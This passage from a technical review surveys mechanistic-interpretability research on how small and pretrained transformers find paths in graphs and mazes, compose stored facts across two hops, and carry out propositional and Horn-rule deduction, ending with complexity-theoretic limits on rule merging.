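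More heads improved accuracy, but the eight-head model matched the spectral map least well. None of the experiments changed the map to see whether the model's path changed with it.

### An earlier map of a single graph

Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, had already found a similar mechanism, with stronger evidence. Their model learned one fixed acyclic graph of 200 nodes during training, so it stores the map in its weights and the prompt contains no edges. For the analysis, they used a minimal transformer with one attention head and no MLP.

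The head attended mainly to the goal and the current node. Khona and colleagues therefore imitated the model by adding the head's value vectors for these two nodes, then choosing the node whose token embedding had the largest inner product with the sum. On 500 pairs of nodes absent from the training data, the imitation was 99.8 percent accurate and the model 99.6 percent. On 2,000 pairs, the imitation and the model produced identical paths more than 75 percent of the time.

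The imitation is better evidence than the match with Spectral Line Navigation, because it uses the model's own vectors and the researchers compared whole paths. The inner product between the goal's vector and a node's embedding also falls as the distance between the two nodes grows, so nodes near the goal score higher. Khona and colleagues use this to explain why the model's paths were shorter than the average path between the same nodes. About 20 entries per vector were enough for all 200 nodes.

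### What maze-solving models store

Studies of mazes include the interventions missing from the work on spectral maps, but they concern a different kind of map. A maze is a graph whose nodes are the cells of a grid. The prompt lists the open connections between neighbouring cells in random order, followed by the start and the target. Each cell has its own token, which stands for the same grid position in every maze.

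Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, found that the residual stream at a single token can encode the whole maze. They took the residual stream of their best model, which has 12 layers, at the token that opens the path, and trained one linear probe on it for each possible wall. The probes worked best at layer 2, where their average accuracy was above 90 percent. That average includes the outer walls, which are easy to predict because they are always present.

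The model sometimes crossed walls it had stored. On unseen 6 × 6 mazes with forks, 99.2 percent of its paths reached the target, but only 84.0 percent stayed within the open connections, so at least 15 percent reached the target by crossing a wall. A tendency to move towards the target's grid position could cause this, and the token embeddings do reflect grid distance over short ranges, but other errors could produce the same result.

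Ivanitskiy and colleagues also describe adjacency heads, which attend to the cells one open step from the current one. The head they analysed is in a smaller model, trained on mazes without forks. They found no clear linear map in that model, so there is no evidence that the head reads a map like the one in the larger model. Some other models solved mazes well without a map that linear probes could decode.

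Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, showed that maze-solving transformers use the connections between cells that they store. They studied two six-layer models, which solved 96.6 and 94.3 percent of mazes. In the first layer, certain attention heads, which the researchers call connectivity heads, attend from the semicolon after each connection to its two cells and copy them to the semicolon's position.

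Spies and colleagues looked for the stored connections independently by training sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each residual vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. The model with rotary position encoding had a separate feature for each connection, while the model with learned position vectors used a specific feature for each connection plus a general one shared by all of them. Switching off the contribution of the connectivity heads changed these features, which links the autoencoder results to the analysis of the heads.

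The researchers then switched individual features on or off, using 200 mazes for each connection. In one example, they switched on the feature for a connection missing from the prompt, and the model wrote a path through the new opening. Adding connections worked better than removing them. In the model with learned positions, additions changed the path as intended in 35 percent of cases and removals in none. But the removal test needed mazes with more connections than this model could handle, so the failure to remove connections is weak evidence about how the model uses the features.

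These experiments show that the first layer assembles the edges and that later layers rely on them. They don't show how the later layers find the path, because backward chaining, merging and a distance map could all use a complete list of open connections. *One Model, Two Roles* (2026) adds evidence from another architecture, a transformer that runs the same layers repeatedly and alternates between two kinds of update. That model needs both local and wider attention to solve most mazes. Interfering with one update's attention to neighbouring cells nearly eliminated complete solutions, and confining that update's attention to those cells left only 1.6 percent of mazes solved.

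### Greedy movement as search

Moving to the neighbour that looks closest to the goal is not in itself a search, because the model doesn't follow alternatives and can't back out of a dead end. The depth-first construction of Ma and Sojoudi can backtrack because one of its heads counts visits to each node. Spectral Line Navigation keeps no such record, so the edge it has just used is a candidate again at the next node. If no other edge is closer to the target, the algorithm can go back and forth forever.

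To build an accurate map of distances from a new edge list in one forward pass, a model would have to combine many edges, which is as much multi-step work as a search. The model of Khona and colleagues learned the distances during training, so its forward pass only looks them up. It is unclear how much of the work the forward pass does in the two-layer models of Cohen and colleagues.

Greedy movement reaches the goal if every node has a neighbour that is closer on the map. It takes a shortest path only if the neighbour it chooses at each step is also one of the closest in the graph. Steinerberger (2020), in *A Spectral Approach to the Shortest Path Problem*, proposed a related method that meets the first condition but not always the second. It assigns 0 to the goal and positive values to all other nodes, chosen so that neighbours differ as little as possible, and then always moves to the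 neighbour with the lowest value. Steinerberger proved that this always reaches the goal and takes the shortest path on trees. In one graph with cycles, it took 22 steps on a route that needed only 17, but its paths were on average only 0.08 steps longer than the shortest ones.

The spectral approach can find paths that are arbitrarily many times longer than the shortest one. Yancey and Yancey (2020), in *Remarks on the Spectral Approach to Finding Short Paths*, join two nodes u and v by one edge and by many separate routes of ℓ edges each. The last node before v on any of these routes is two edges from u, through v. With enough routes, the method instead goes from there to u along the other ℓ − 1 edges of the route, because the single edge between u and v has too little influence on the map. Spectral Line Navigation uses a different map, so this example doesn't directly apply to it. Yancey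 and Yancey also give a condition that guarantees shortest paths, which is that every step lowers the value by the same amount. But the values are then just the true distances on another scale, so computing them already solves the problem.

Near-ties are a more ordinary source of error. If one route is only slightly longer than another, their first edges may be almost equally far from the target on the map, and a small distortion can make the wrong edge look closer. These were the hardest problems for the two-layer models, which often gave some probability to paths just one edge too long, though models with more heads did better.

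Distances on such a map can also become uninformative as graphs grow. The commute time between two nodes is the average number of steps a random walk takes to go from one to the other and back. *A Tractable Approach to Finding Closest Truncated-commute-time Neighbors in Large Graphs* (2012) explains that it equals a squared distance on a map derived from the Laplacian. Von Luxburg and Radl (2010), in *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading*, proved that in several common kinds of large random graph, the rescaled commute time between nodes u and v approaches 1/d_u + 1/d_v, where d_u and d_v are their degrees. The distance between two nodes on the map then reflects how many neighbours each has and almost nothing about the route between them. Spectral Line Navigation uses fewer coordinates and scales them differently, so it may not fail in the same way, but Cohen and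 colleagues tested it only on graphs of up to ten nodes.

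## Graphs and facts stored in the weights

Cohen and colleagues gave their models a new graph in every prompt, whereas Khona and colleagues' model learned a single graph during training. The models in both studies write out a path from start to goal, but success means something different in each case.

When a graph is stored in the weights, each label always stands for the same node, and the prompt names only the start and the goal. Generalising means finding paths between pairs of nodes in that graph that were not paired in the training questions. Even a model that did this perfectly would not work on another graph. When the graph is in the prompt instead, the labels mean something new each time, so the weights can only contain a procedure, and the test of generalisation is whether the model can find paths in new graphs.

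Every layer can read an edge list in the prompt, because the residual stream carries it through the whole model. But later layers can't look up an edge stored in an earlier layer's weights, so a second lookup may need a second copy of the facts. A model can also learn what follows from the edges during training and store that in its weights, as the model of Khona and colleagues did with distances.

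### Reachability observed in training

In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on paths through one directed graph. Each training sequence gives a start, a goal and a path between them. To continue a path, the model must choose a child of the current node from which the goal is still reachable. In principle, one layer with one attention head is enough. *ALPINE* gives weights that store the edges in the MLP and the reachable pairs in the attention head, and a model with these weights finds a valid path for each such pair with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

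Training does not reliably find such weights. In a simplified one-layer model, the score of a possible next node k is

$$W^M_{i,k} + W^V_{t,k},$$

where i is the current node and t the goal. The first matrix should record which nodes i points to, and the second which nodes lead to t. The gradient of the training loss for an entry of the second matrix is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W^V_{t,k}} = -\sum_i N_{i,t,k} + \sum_i N_{i,t}\,\hat{p}_{i,t}(k).$$

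Here N_{i,t,k} is the number of times k follows i in training paths to t, N_{i,t} is the total over all k, and p̂ is the probability the model assigns to k. If no training path to t moves to k, the first term is zero and the second is positive. Training then keeps lowering the weight, even if k leads to t. The start of a path doesn't count as observed, because the model never has to predict it as a next step.

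The problem appears with just four nodes of the two-branch graph, joined by the edges R→a1, R→b1 and a1→a2. The training data contains each edge as a separate one-step path, and the model then has to get from R to a2. In the table, a stored relation scores 1 and a missing one scores 0.

| Next node | Edge from R | Observed on the way to a2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
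| a2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model does not favor a1, although the training data contains both edges of the path. Suppose we add a node x and a training path x→a1→a2. Now a1 appears on the way to a2, so its total rises to 2 and the model takes the right step from R. It can take this step for a new pair of nodes without joining any paths.

Trained models had the same weakness. In the one-layer models of Wang, Shen and colleagues, the weights for true but unobserved reachability were almost as low as those for unreachable nodes. The accuracies below come from Zhong, Liao and colleagues' *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025). They trained one-layer models on random acyclic graphs of 100 nodes and grouped the test pairs by the nearest node the model had observed on the way to the goal.

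| Nearest observed node | Correct paths (%) |
|---|---|
| The start itself | 92.6 |
| A child of the start | 86.6 |
| A grandchild of the start | 63.8 |
| None of these | 30.8 |

Some of the successes in the last two rows are probably luck, since several children of a node may lead to the goal in a random graph. Wang, Shen and colleagues tried up to six layers and six heads, but this did not remove the gap.

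They blame the training objective, arguing that a model that inferred unobserved reachability would have a higher training loss. This holds for the simplified model, which uses the same weight for a1 on the way to a2 whatever the current node is. But no training sequence in the four-node example contains a step from R towards a2. If a model could treat this combination separately, getting it right would not change its training loss, so the objective neither rewards the inference nor rules it out.

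Changing the training objective helps somewhat. When Zhong and colleagues trained models to predict the next two or three tokens instead of only one, the best versions reached 73 percent in the third row of the table and 45 percent in the fourth.

### Two lookups need two copies

A fact such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" is an edge labeled with the relation "wife". Together with "Michelle was born in 1964", it answers the two-hop question of when Barack's wife was born. Michelle is called the bridge because she links the two facts.

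Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities. They derived two-hop facts from 95 percent of these facts and added about 270,000 of the two-hop facts to the training data. The model saw the other 5 percent only as single facts. After about 14,000 training steps, it had fitted over 99 percent of the training data but answered at most 9 percent of new two-hop questions about the facts used in derivations. With roughly 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them, a late generalisation known as grokking. On two-hop questions about the facts seen only singly, accuracy stayed at zero even after two million steps.

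To find out why, the researchers used activation patching and the logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector into token scores as if it came from the last layer. In the grokked model, the lower layers look up the first fact and place the bridge at the position of the first relation by layer 5. The bridge was already readable at that position before grokking, but it had little effect on the answer. The grokked model's upper layers combine the bridge with the second relation and look up the answer. Early in training, the model had apparently memorised each two-hop fact separately.

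Wang, Yue and colleagues explain the change by how much each solution must store. Memorising everything means storing about 310,000 facts in this experiment, while the two-stage circuit stores at most two copies of the 40,000 single facts. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, favours the solution that stores less. Consistent with this, grokking came sooner when the training data contained more two-hop facts per single fact, while adding data in the same proportions made no difference.

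The two copies also explain the failures. Training on single facts stores them in the lower layers, but the upper layers store only facts that served as the second step of some training example. When a question depends on a fact held out of those examples, the model still finds the right bridge, but its upper layers lack the fact needed for the second step. Sharing weights between layers improved the results.

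The researchers also trained models to compare two entities, for example by age. This task needs only one copy of each fact, because the lower layers look up both ages at once, at different positions, and the upper layers then compare them. These models also handled facts that had appeared in training only individually, never in a comparison.

### Composing facts or storing the composition

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly by composing two stored facts or by using a stored link directly from the subject to the answer. Editing one of the facts would show which method the model used. If someone edited the weights to change who Barack's wife is, a model that composes the facts would give the new wife's birth year, while a model that uses the direct link would still answer 1964.

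Later work on how two-hop reasoning emerges suggests that stored links are more common than they had seemed. *How do transformers learn implicit reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) traces success on new combinations to bridges that already appear in two-hop training examples, as summarized in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025). Lin and colleagues trained models only on single facts, such as "a, r1 → b" and "b, r2 → c", and found that the models could not answer "a, r1, r2". This training doesn't require a model to represent b the same way as the output of the first fact and as the input of the second. When the researchers replaced b in the second fact with the model's internal state after "a, r1", the model failed to produce c.

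Their remedy, the identity bridge, is a set of extra training examples that map each bridge to itself ("b → b"). In the simplest setting, several types of transformer trained with these examples answered nearly all two-hop questions, although their training included none.

A much simpler model can also do this without composing the two facts. It gives each input token a fixed list of scores for all possible outputs and adds up the lists for a, r1 and r2, without first looking up b. The identity examples and the second fact teach it to give high scores to both b and c when the input is b. Training also favours weights in which tokens share structure, so a, which already raises the score of b, comes to raise the score of c as well. The scores for r2 favour answers of the right kind, so the model selects c. For the simplest setting, Lin and colleagues prove that this model succeeds with the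 identity bridge and fails without it.

Standard GPT-2 models had similar score patterns. Their accuracy also fell, much like the simple model's, when each subject had up to nine first relations that each led to a different answer. A stored link would explain this drop, because a link from the subject alone doesn't specify which answer is correct. Smaller initial weights or stronger weight decay restored much of the accuracy and brought the internal state after "a, r1" closer to that of b. The larger models may therefore be doing something closer to composition, but similar states don't show that the model looks up the second fact from b.

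In a harder version of the comparison task, Wang, Yue and colleagues withheld the attribute values of some entities and gave only comparisons between these and other entities. The trained model was 99.3 percent accurate on comparisons between two entities whose values were withheld. It had inferred and stored most of the missing values during training, so the forward pass only had to compare them.

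### A geometry of the whole graph

Training can also store something about the whole graph in the vectors for its nodes. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) shows this with star graphs. When the star graph is given in the prompt, models trained in the usual way fail even on small graphs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead had 12-layer transformers memorise a single star graph with up to 10,000 branches and, by their count, 50,000 nodes.

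The models learned every edge in both directions. For three quarters of the leaves, they also learned to write the path from the root to the leaf. On the remaining leaves, accuracy reached 100 percent in some settings, compared with 1 in 10,000 for choosing a branch at random. The models could still learn the task when the path examples trained them to predict only the first node after the root, which is the hard one to predict.

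If the weights stored only separate edges, the model would have to chain up to ten lookups to find that node, and training would correct only the final result. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect the difficulty of learning such a chain to grow exponentially with its length. They distinguish two ways of storing a graph, by how the model scores node v as a neighbour of node u:

$$\Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v) \quad\text{or}\quad \Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v).$$

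In associative memory, on the left, the node vectors Φ are arbitrary and the matrix W stores the edges. In geometric memory, on the right, the vectors encode the graph's structure, so nodes that are close in the graph have similar vectors even if they never appeared together in training. To find the first step towards a leaf, the model then only has to pick the child of the root whose vector is most similar to the leaf's.

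The trained models had such vectors. A leaf's vector was closer to that of the first node on its own branch than to those of the first nodes on other branches, even for branches left out of the path examples. Models whose node vectors were frozen at their initial values failed to learn to compose. Because one comparison of stored vectors can give the answer, success on a ten-node path is not evidence that a model takes ten hidden steps.

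These models inferred relations that appeared only in pieces in their training data, which the models in *ALPINE* failed to do. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that the earlier models failed because they trained on paths rather than separate edges. This can't be the full explanation, because Zhong and colleagues included every edge as a one-step path and their models still failed. However, a one-step path comes after a prompt that names the goal, so a model can copy the goal without recalling the edge. The graphs also differ. On a star graph, being close to the leaf is enough to identify the right branch, while in a random directed graph a node can be close to the goal and have no path to it. On trees that fork at every node, the geometric models still did better than chance, but they had much more difficulty when the test paths shared no branches with the training paths.

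Why the geometry arises is an open question in the 2026 version of the paper, which tests and rejects several obvious answers:

- The path examples are not necessary, because the geometry also appeared in models trained only on edges.
- Lack of room is not the reason, because the same small networks could store their graphs associatively when the node vectors were frozen.
- The geometry is not easier to find. On a tiny star graph, associative storage took two training steps and the geometry about 100.
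- It is hardly more compact. A star graph has about as many edges as nodes, so a list of edges takes at most about twice as much space as the node vectors.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that training a network with nothing between its input and output vectors favours the main eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian. These are much like the spectral coordinates that Cohen and colleagues looked for in the prompt setting. But this network can't store a separate list of edges, so the finding doesn't explain why deeper models, which can, tend to learn the geometry instead. The scale of the initial weights seems to affect which of the two a model learns. In a small network trained on a ring of nodes, small initial vectors consistently led to a geometry, while larger ones sometimes led to associative storage.

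## Deduction from rules and facts given in the prompt

A prompt can also list rules and facts and ask what follows from them. The basic inference is modus ponens, which derives B from the rule "if A then B" and the fact A. Forward chaining repeats this step, adding each conclusion to the facts, until it has proved the statement in question or nothing new follows. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, trained small transformers to write out such derivations.

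If every rule has a single premise, as in the example about Alice, forward chaining is path-finding, but deduction can be harder in other ways. A path to the goal always existed in the tree task of Brinkmann and colleagues, whereas a statement may not follow from the rules, so a model also has to recognise when a chain of rules stops before reaching it. Facts can also be false. If K is false, the rule "K implies D" leaves D undetermined, although Lazić and colleagues count anything unprovable as false. A rule can also contain an operator, as in "A or B implies C", in which case it matters which of the two facts the model cites.

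Most prompts also contain distractors, which are rules and facts irrelevant to the question. These have to be chosen carefully to rule out shortcuts. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) tests whether a model can trace a variable to its value through up to four assignments. Its programs include long distractor chains, because otherwise a model could score well by choosing the value at the end of the longest chain.

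### Five implications and a query

Maltoni and Ferrara, who found the clue in the tree data, also trained a model on implications between letters. Each prompt lists five of them in random order and then a query, for example:

E→F, C→K, B→C, A→B, D→E; does A→K follow?

The query A→K follows from the rules, because A leads to B, B to C and C to K. The query A→F does not follow, because no rule starts with K, so the chain from A ends there. F appears only at the end of a separate chain that starts with D. For both queries the model should write A→B, B→C, C→K and two blanks, which pad the answer to five rules, and then end with 1 for A→K or 0 for A→F.

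The model has two layers with one attention head each and no MLPs. After training on 3,072 examples, it got every token right in practically all of the 1,024 validation answers. Memorisation can't explain this, since there are about 280 billion possible prompts with a false query. (The paper gives 469 billion because it counts most of them twice. Replacing the first letter of one rule breaks a chain in the same way as replacing the last letter of the rule before it.) Only about one training run in five converged within 250 epochs.

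The circuits have three jobs, which the table shows for the example.

| Current token | Layer 1 copies in | Layer 2 looks for | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arrow after A | A | a rule that starts with A | B |
| The comma after A→B | B | a rule that starts with B | B |
| The dash before the verdict | K or F, from the query | that letter at the end of a written rule | 1 or 0 |

The first row, rule completion, works like an ordinary induction head. The second row is rule chaining. Layer 1 has already delivered the B that the model writes next, so the lookup probably serves to check that a rule starting with B exists. After C→K the search fails, and the model has to write a blank. Maltoni and Ferrara explain their circuits on a complete chain of five rules, which needs no blanks, and don't trace how a failed search produces a blank. This gap matters because attention weights always sum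 to one, so a head that finds no match still copies something.

To make its final decision, the model compares the query with the chain it has written. K is at the end of the third rule, so the verdict on A→K is 1. F is not in the written chain, so the verdict on A→F is 0. The model has to leave the original list of rules out of this search, because F appears there in E→F.

On 4,096 new examples, the layer 2 head gave the expected position 99.2 percent of its attention in rule completion and 99.8 percent in rule chaining. Maltoni and Ferrara give no such figure for the final decision. They infer how the model makes it mainly from average attention on true examples, and they did not intervene on any of the circuits. The course of training offers some independent support. After 50 epochs, one model wrote every chain correctly, but only 54.7 percent of its verdicts were right. About 15 epochs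 later, it had learned to judge the chains too.

### Reading queries and keys as letters

To check what the head searches for, Maltoni and Ferrara needed to decode its queries, keys and values. The logit lens can't do this directly, because each of these vectors is the residual vector x multiplied by a weight matrix W, which rearranges its contents. They therefore undo the multiplication, but only in part. Any such matrix can be written as

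$$W = U\Sigma V^\top,$$

where the diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, which measure how strongly W responds to different directions in x. Keeping only the k largest gives the truncated pseudoinverse, and applying it to the vector Wx gives

$$W_k^+ (Wx) = V_k\Sigma_k^{-1}U_k^\top\, Wx = V_kV_k^\top x.$$

This is the part of x that lies along the k directions on which W has the largest effect. The logit lens then converts it into scores for letters. An exact inverse would return all of x, including the parts the head doesn't use.

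The expected letter almost always came first, with an average rank between 1.000 and 1.040 for queries, keys and values. The result for keys is less informative because the method needed about 110 of 128 directions, compared with about 50 for queries and values, so the decoded key is nearly the whole residual vector. Maltoni and Ferrara found these cut-offs by experiment and have no rule yet for setting them in advance.

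### The verdict without the steps

When the model had to give its verdict immediately, it memorised the training set and did little better than chance on new prompts, even with six layers, eight heads per layer and 150,000 examples. Six layers would be enough to follow five rules at one rule per layer, so the problem was not a lack of depth.

On an earlier version of the data, a model with only two layers learned to give the right verdict without writing any steps. But it had no induction heads, and tests showed that it counted the distinct letters in the prompt. Counting worked because every true chain used all five rules and six letters, and only the false examples contained a seventh letter.

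A yes-or-no answer gives a model very little information about how to reach it. Other small models have learned to chain rules within one forward pass when the chain is only two rules long and the answer is its final conclusion.

### Two hops among distractors

In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with three layers and one head per layer on prompts that each contain five unconnected chains of the form A→B, B→C. The rules from different chains are mixed together, but the first rule of each chain always comes before the second. The prompt ends with the A of one chain, and the model has to output that chain's C.

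During roughly the first 400 training steps, the model learned to divide its probability about equally among the five ends, which made it right about one time in five. Its accuracy jumped around step 800 and soon reached nearly 100 percent.

The model makes this guess by counting where letters appear in the rules. In the last layer, the final position attends equally to the second letter of every rule. Each of these letters raises its own logit and lowers the logits of letters that started an earlier rule. By step 400, an end raised its own logit by 7.14 on average and lowered those of the earlier bridges, the middle letters of the chains, by 1.55 each. A bridge's logit rises when it is the second letter of one rule and then falls because it is the first letter of another, but an end never starts a rule, so its logit isn't lowered this way. The tree model's fallback guess uses the same method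 with the signs reversed, since there the right answer is a node that has children.

The mechanism behind the final accuracy, which Guo and colleagues call sequential query, follows one rule per layer:

1. Layer 1 copies the first letter of each rule to the position of the second.
2. In layer 2, the final position, which holds A, finds the B that has A stored with it and copies B.
3. In layer 3, the final position uses B to find C in the same way.

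This is the climb at the last position again, but in the forward direction, which works here because each letter starts only one rule.

Theorists had proposed another solution, in which C's position first collects A by way of B, so that the final position can go from A to C in one lookup. Repeating this step would double the distance covered with each layer, much like set merging. The trained model did not use this solution, but that is little evidence about longer chains, because with only two rules both solutions need three layers and the faster one has no advantage.

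To explain the jump, Guo and colleagues reduced the final mechanism to three adjustable numbers, α, β and γ, one for each layer. The weight that each layer gives to the correct position is

$$w_1 = S(\alpha),\quad w_2 = S(\beta w_1),\quad w_3 = S(\gamma w_1 w_2),\qquad S(u) = \frac{e^u}{e^u + M},$$

where M grows with the number of competing positions. The match in layer 3 is multiplied by both earlier weights. While these are small, a change in γ hardly affects the answer, so training makes almost no progress until all three numbers take off together. In simulation the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then fell suddenly. The early gains of the full transformer are missing, as they should be if those gains came from guessing. But the simulation only shows that sequential query can produce such a jump by itself. The researchers did not block the guessing stage in the transformer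 to see what would happen.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*, found the same layer-by-layer lookup in a three-layer model. They also explain how it can handle labels that were not in the training data. Each lookup multiplies a label's vector by several weight matrices in a row, and in the trained model their product is close to the identity, so a label matches only itself, whatever its vector is. The model was still right more than 82 percent of the time when one label in the middle of the chain was new.

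That test was fairly mild, since the model never had to write the unfamiliar label or distinguish it from another one. Lazić and colleagues show why several unfamiliar labels cause trouble. Many transformers use the same vectors to read labels and to write them. If two labels never occur in the training data, training pushes both vectors away from the same outputs, and weight decay shrinks the difference between them. The vectors become nearly identical, so the model can hardly tell one variable from the other. Lazić and colleagues remedied this by combining more varied training data, an extra head that copies input tokens directly, and label vectors that are frozen or periodically reset.

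### Do larger models guess?

Guo and colleagues believed that large language models were stuck in the guessing phase. In Llama2-7B, one distracting chain halved the probability of the right answer, and with more chains, the end of the right chain was hardly more likely than the end of any wrong one. They predicted that a little fine-tuning would make the model jump out of this phase. After training on 1,000 prompts with a single distracting chain, the model also handled prompts with four. The prediction held, but any mechanism that follows the rules would pass this test, so the result doesn't show that the model uses sequential query.

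Larger models no longer guess on short chains of facts. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered without writing any reasoning, with 16 decoy chains in the prompt. All were at least 94 percent accurate on chains of up to three facts. At six facts, Kimi fell to 29 percent and the others were at chance. Smaller pretrained models still guess. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens, on prompts with three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. None reliably beat the 33 percent expected from chance.

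### Choosing which fact to cite

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems*, added truth values and operators. A typical prompt for their small models has five rules and eight variables:

P→T, V→E, K→D, (D or E)→A, T→S. K and P are true and V is false. What is the truth value of A?

The model has to write a minimal proof, which here begins with "K is true" and continues through D to A. The first word is the hard part, because the model must work out that A depends on K and V but not on P, and that under "or" the true fact is enough to determine A. If the rule were "D and E", the proof would have to start with V, which is false.

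The smallest model that always got the whole proof right had three layers with three heads each and no MLPs. When the question is about S, at the end of the plain chain, more than 90 percent of its third layer's attention goes to the query position, where a linear probe can already read the right first word with over 97 percent accuracy. When the question is about A, less than 5 percent goes there, and the layer attends to the rules and facts instead.

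A single direction in the output of layer 2 controls this switch. Hong and colleagues estimated it by averaging that output over 1,000 questions about the plain chain. When they subtracted the average, the model consistently gave the right first word for the other chain. When they added it on questions about A, attention moved to the query position as expected, but the first word was wrong for the plain chain more than 90 percent of the time. This is probably because the model's activations didn't contain the plain chain's answer when the question was about A. No probe could recover it with more than 33 percent accuracy.

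For questions about A, the first two layers produce only part of the answer. A probe trained to read the first word from the activations after layer 2 always gave a true variable if the operator was "or" and a false one if it was "and", but sometimes gave a variable that A does not depend on, such as P. In layer 3, two heads together identify the two facts on which A depends, and a probe after this layer gives the right word every time. So the model seems to select facts first by truth value and then by relevance. Hong and colleagues say that they have not fully confirmed this last step.

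They tested whether layer 3 uses the partial answer by replacing the layer 2 activation at the answer position with the one from a prompt with the opposite operator. Accuracy fell from 100 to 71 percent. It would have fallen to about 50 percent if layer 3 got the operator only from this activation, because with randomly assigned truth values, changing the operator changes the right answer only about half the time. Layer 3 evidently gets some of its information about the operator elsewhere, perhaps directly from the rules.

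### The same deduction in pretrained models

Hong and colleagues found that pretrained models contain separate components for separate steps of reasoning, contrary to what they had expected from the preceding results. They gave Mistral-7B, and later Gemma-2-9B, an easier problem with two rules and five variables. In both models they found four families of attention heads. One family locates the rule the question is about, another moves that information to the answer position, a third finds the relevant facts, and the fourth determines the output word. In Gemma-2-9B, 13 such heads were enough to preserve 94 percent of the model's preference for the right answer when all other heads received activations from a prompt with a different question. Removing any one family destroyed most or all of this preference.

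The small model would therefore have been a poor guide to the larger ones. It selects facts by truth value before identifying the relevant ones, while the pretrained models go from the question to the rule and then to the facts. Both kinds of model contain heads that look things up by matching labels, and these heads seem to carry over better than the order in which a model uses them. A model with three layers and a single fixed template has little need to separate the steps. The two kinds of model also solved problems of different sizes, so scale and pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

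Hong and colleagues also conclude that pretrained models do little with the rules and facts until they reach the question. Their main experiment can't establish this. Its paired prompts differ only in the question, so patching can't detect anything the model computes before the question.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed a fact instead. They studied four models from the Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral families, using prompts such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", in which ¬ means "not". In the middle layers, restoring the original activation at the end of the expression strongly shifted the answer back. That position comes before the question, so information about the facts had reached the expression before the model read the question. Starting early may help when there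 is only one expression to evaluate, whereas in Hong and colleagues' prompts either of two rules could be the relevant one.

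## Deduction that needs several premises at once

Most of the rules so far needed only one true premise, so a single lookup could supply the conclusion. For a rule like "A and B imply C", establishing A isn't enough to conclude C, because B may be false, or the model may not establish B until several steps later. The model has to combine both results, often from different places in the prompt, and can do so only after it has established both.

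A Horn rule has the form A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → B, where ∧ means "and". The forward closure of a set of facts is everything that forward chaining derives from them. If S₀ contains the facts, round t + 1 gives

$$S_{t+1} = S_t \cup \{B : \text{a rule } A_1\wedge\dots\wedge A_n\to B \text{ has all its premises in } S_t\}$$

Suppose A and B are facts and there are six rules:

In the rule set A → C, B → G, B ∧ C → D, A ∧ D → E, C ∧ E → F, G ∧ H → J, the first two rules need one premise each and the last four need two.

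| Round | Rules that apply for the first time | New conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → C, B → G | C, G |
| 2 | B ∧ C → D | D |
| 3 | A ∧ D → E | E |
| 4 | C ∧ E → F | F |
| 5 | none | none |

The round in which a statement first appears is its depth, so F has depth 4. J never appears, because nothing proves H. If we drew an edge from every premise to its conclusion and looked for paths, we would get both wrong. F would be two edges from A, by way of C, and J would be reachable from B. Facts have depth 0, and for any other provable statement q,

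$$d(q) = 1 + \min_{\text{rules for } q}\ \max_{\text{premises } p}\ d(p).$$

With one premise per rule the maximum disappears, and the formula gives the length of a shortest path.

### Why merging stops working

A model can shorten a chain by merging its rules, for instance A → B and B → C into A → C. With n statements there are at most n² merged rules of this kind, so a model has room to store them all. When rules have two premises, merging them can produce rules with more premises. For example, A ∧ D → E and B ∧ C → D merge into A ∧ B ∧ C → E, which has three. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, point out that the number of merged rules can then grow exponentially. If every statement has three rules with two premises each, one round of merging produces up to 27 rules per statement, each with four premises. The next round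 produces up to 27⁵, or about 14 million, per statement.

Complexity theory suggests that no cleverer trick will avoid this in general.

| Problem | Complete for | General method |
|---|---|---|
| Single-premise chains, 2-SAT | NL | following edges |
| Horn rules | P | forward closure |
| Satisfiability (SAT) | NP | trial and error |

SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a list. A clause is a set of alternatives, such as "x or not y". 2-SAT, where each clause has two alternatives, can be treated as a path problem because "x or y" means both "not x implies y" and "not y implies x". The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when some variable and its negation imply each other through chains of these implications. With three alternatives per clause, the problem is NP-complete, as *Parameterized-NL Completeness of Combinatorial Problems by Short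 Logarithmic-Space Reductions* (2022) notes. Schaefer's theorem, which *A Topological Version of Schaefer's Dichotomy Theorem* (2023) restates, classifies problems by the kinds of constraint they allow. All are NP-complete except for a few, including 2-SAT and Horn rules.

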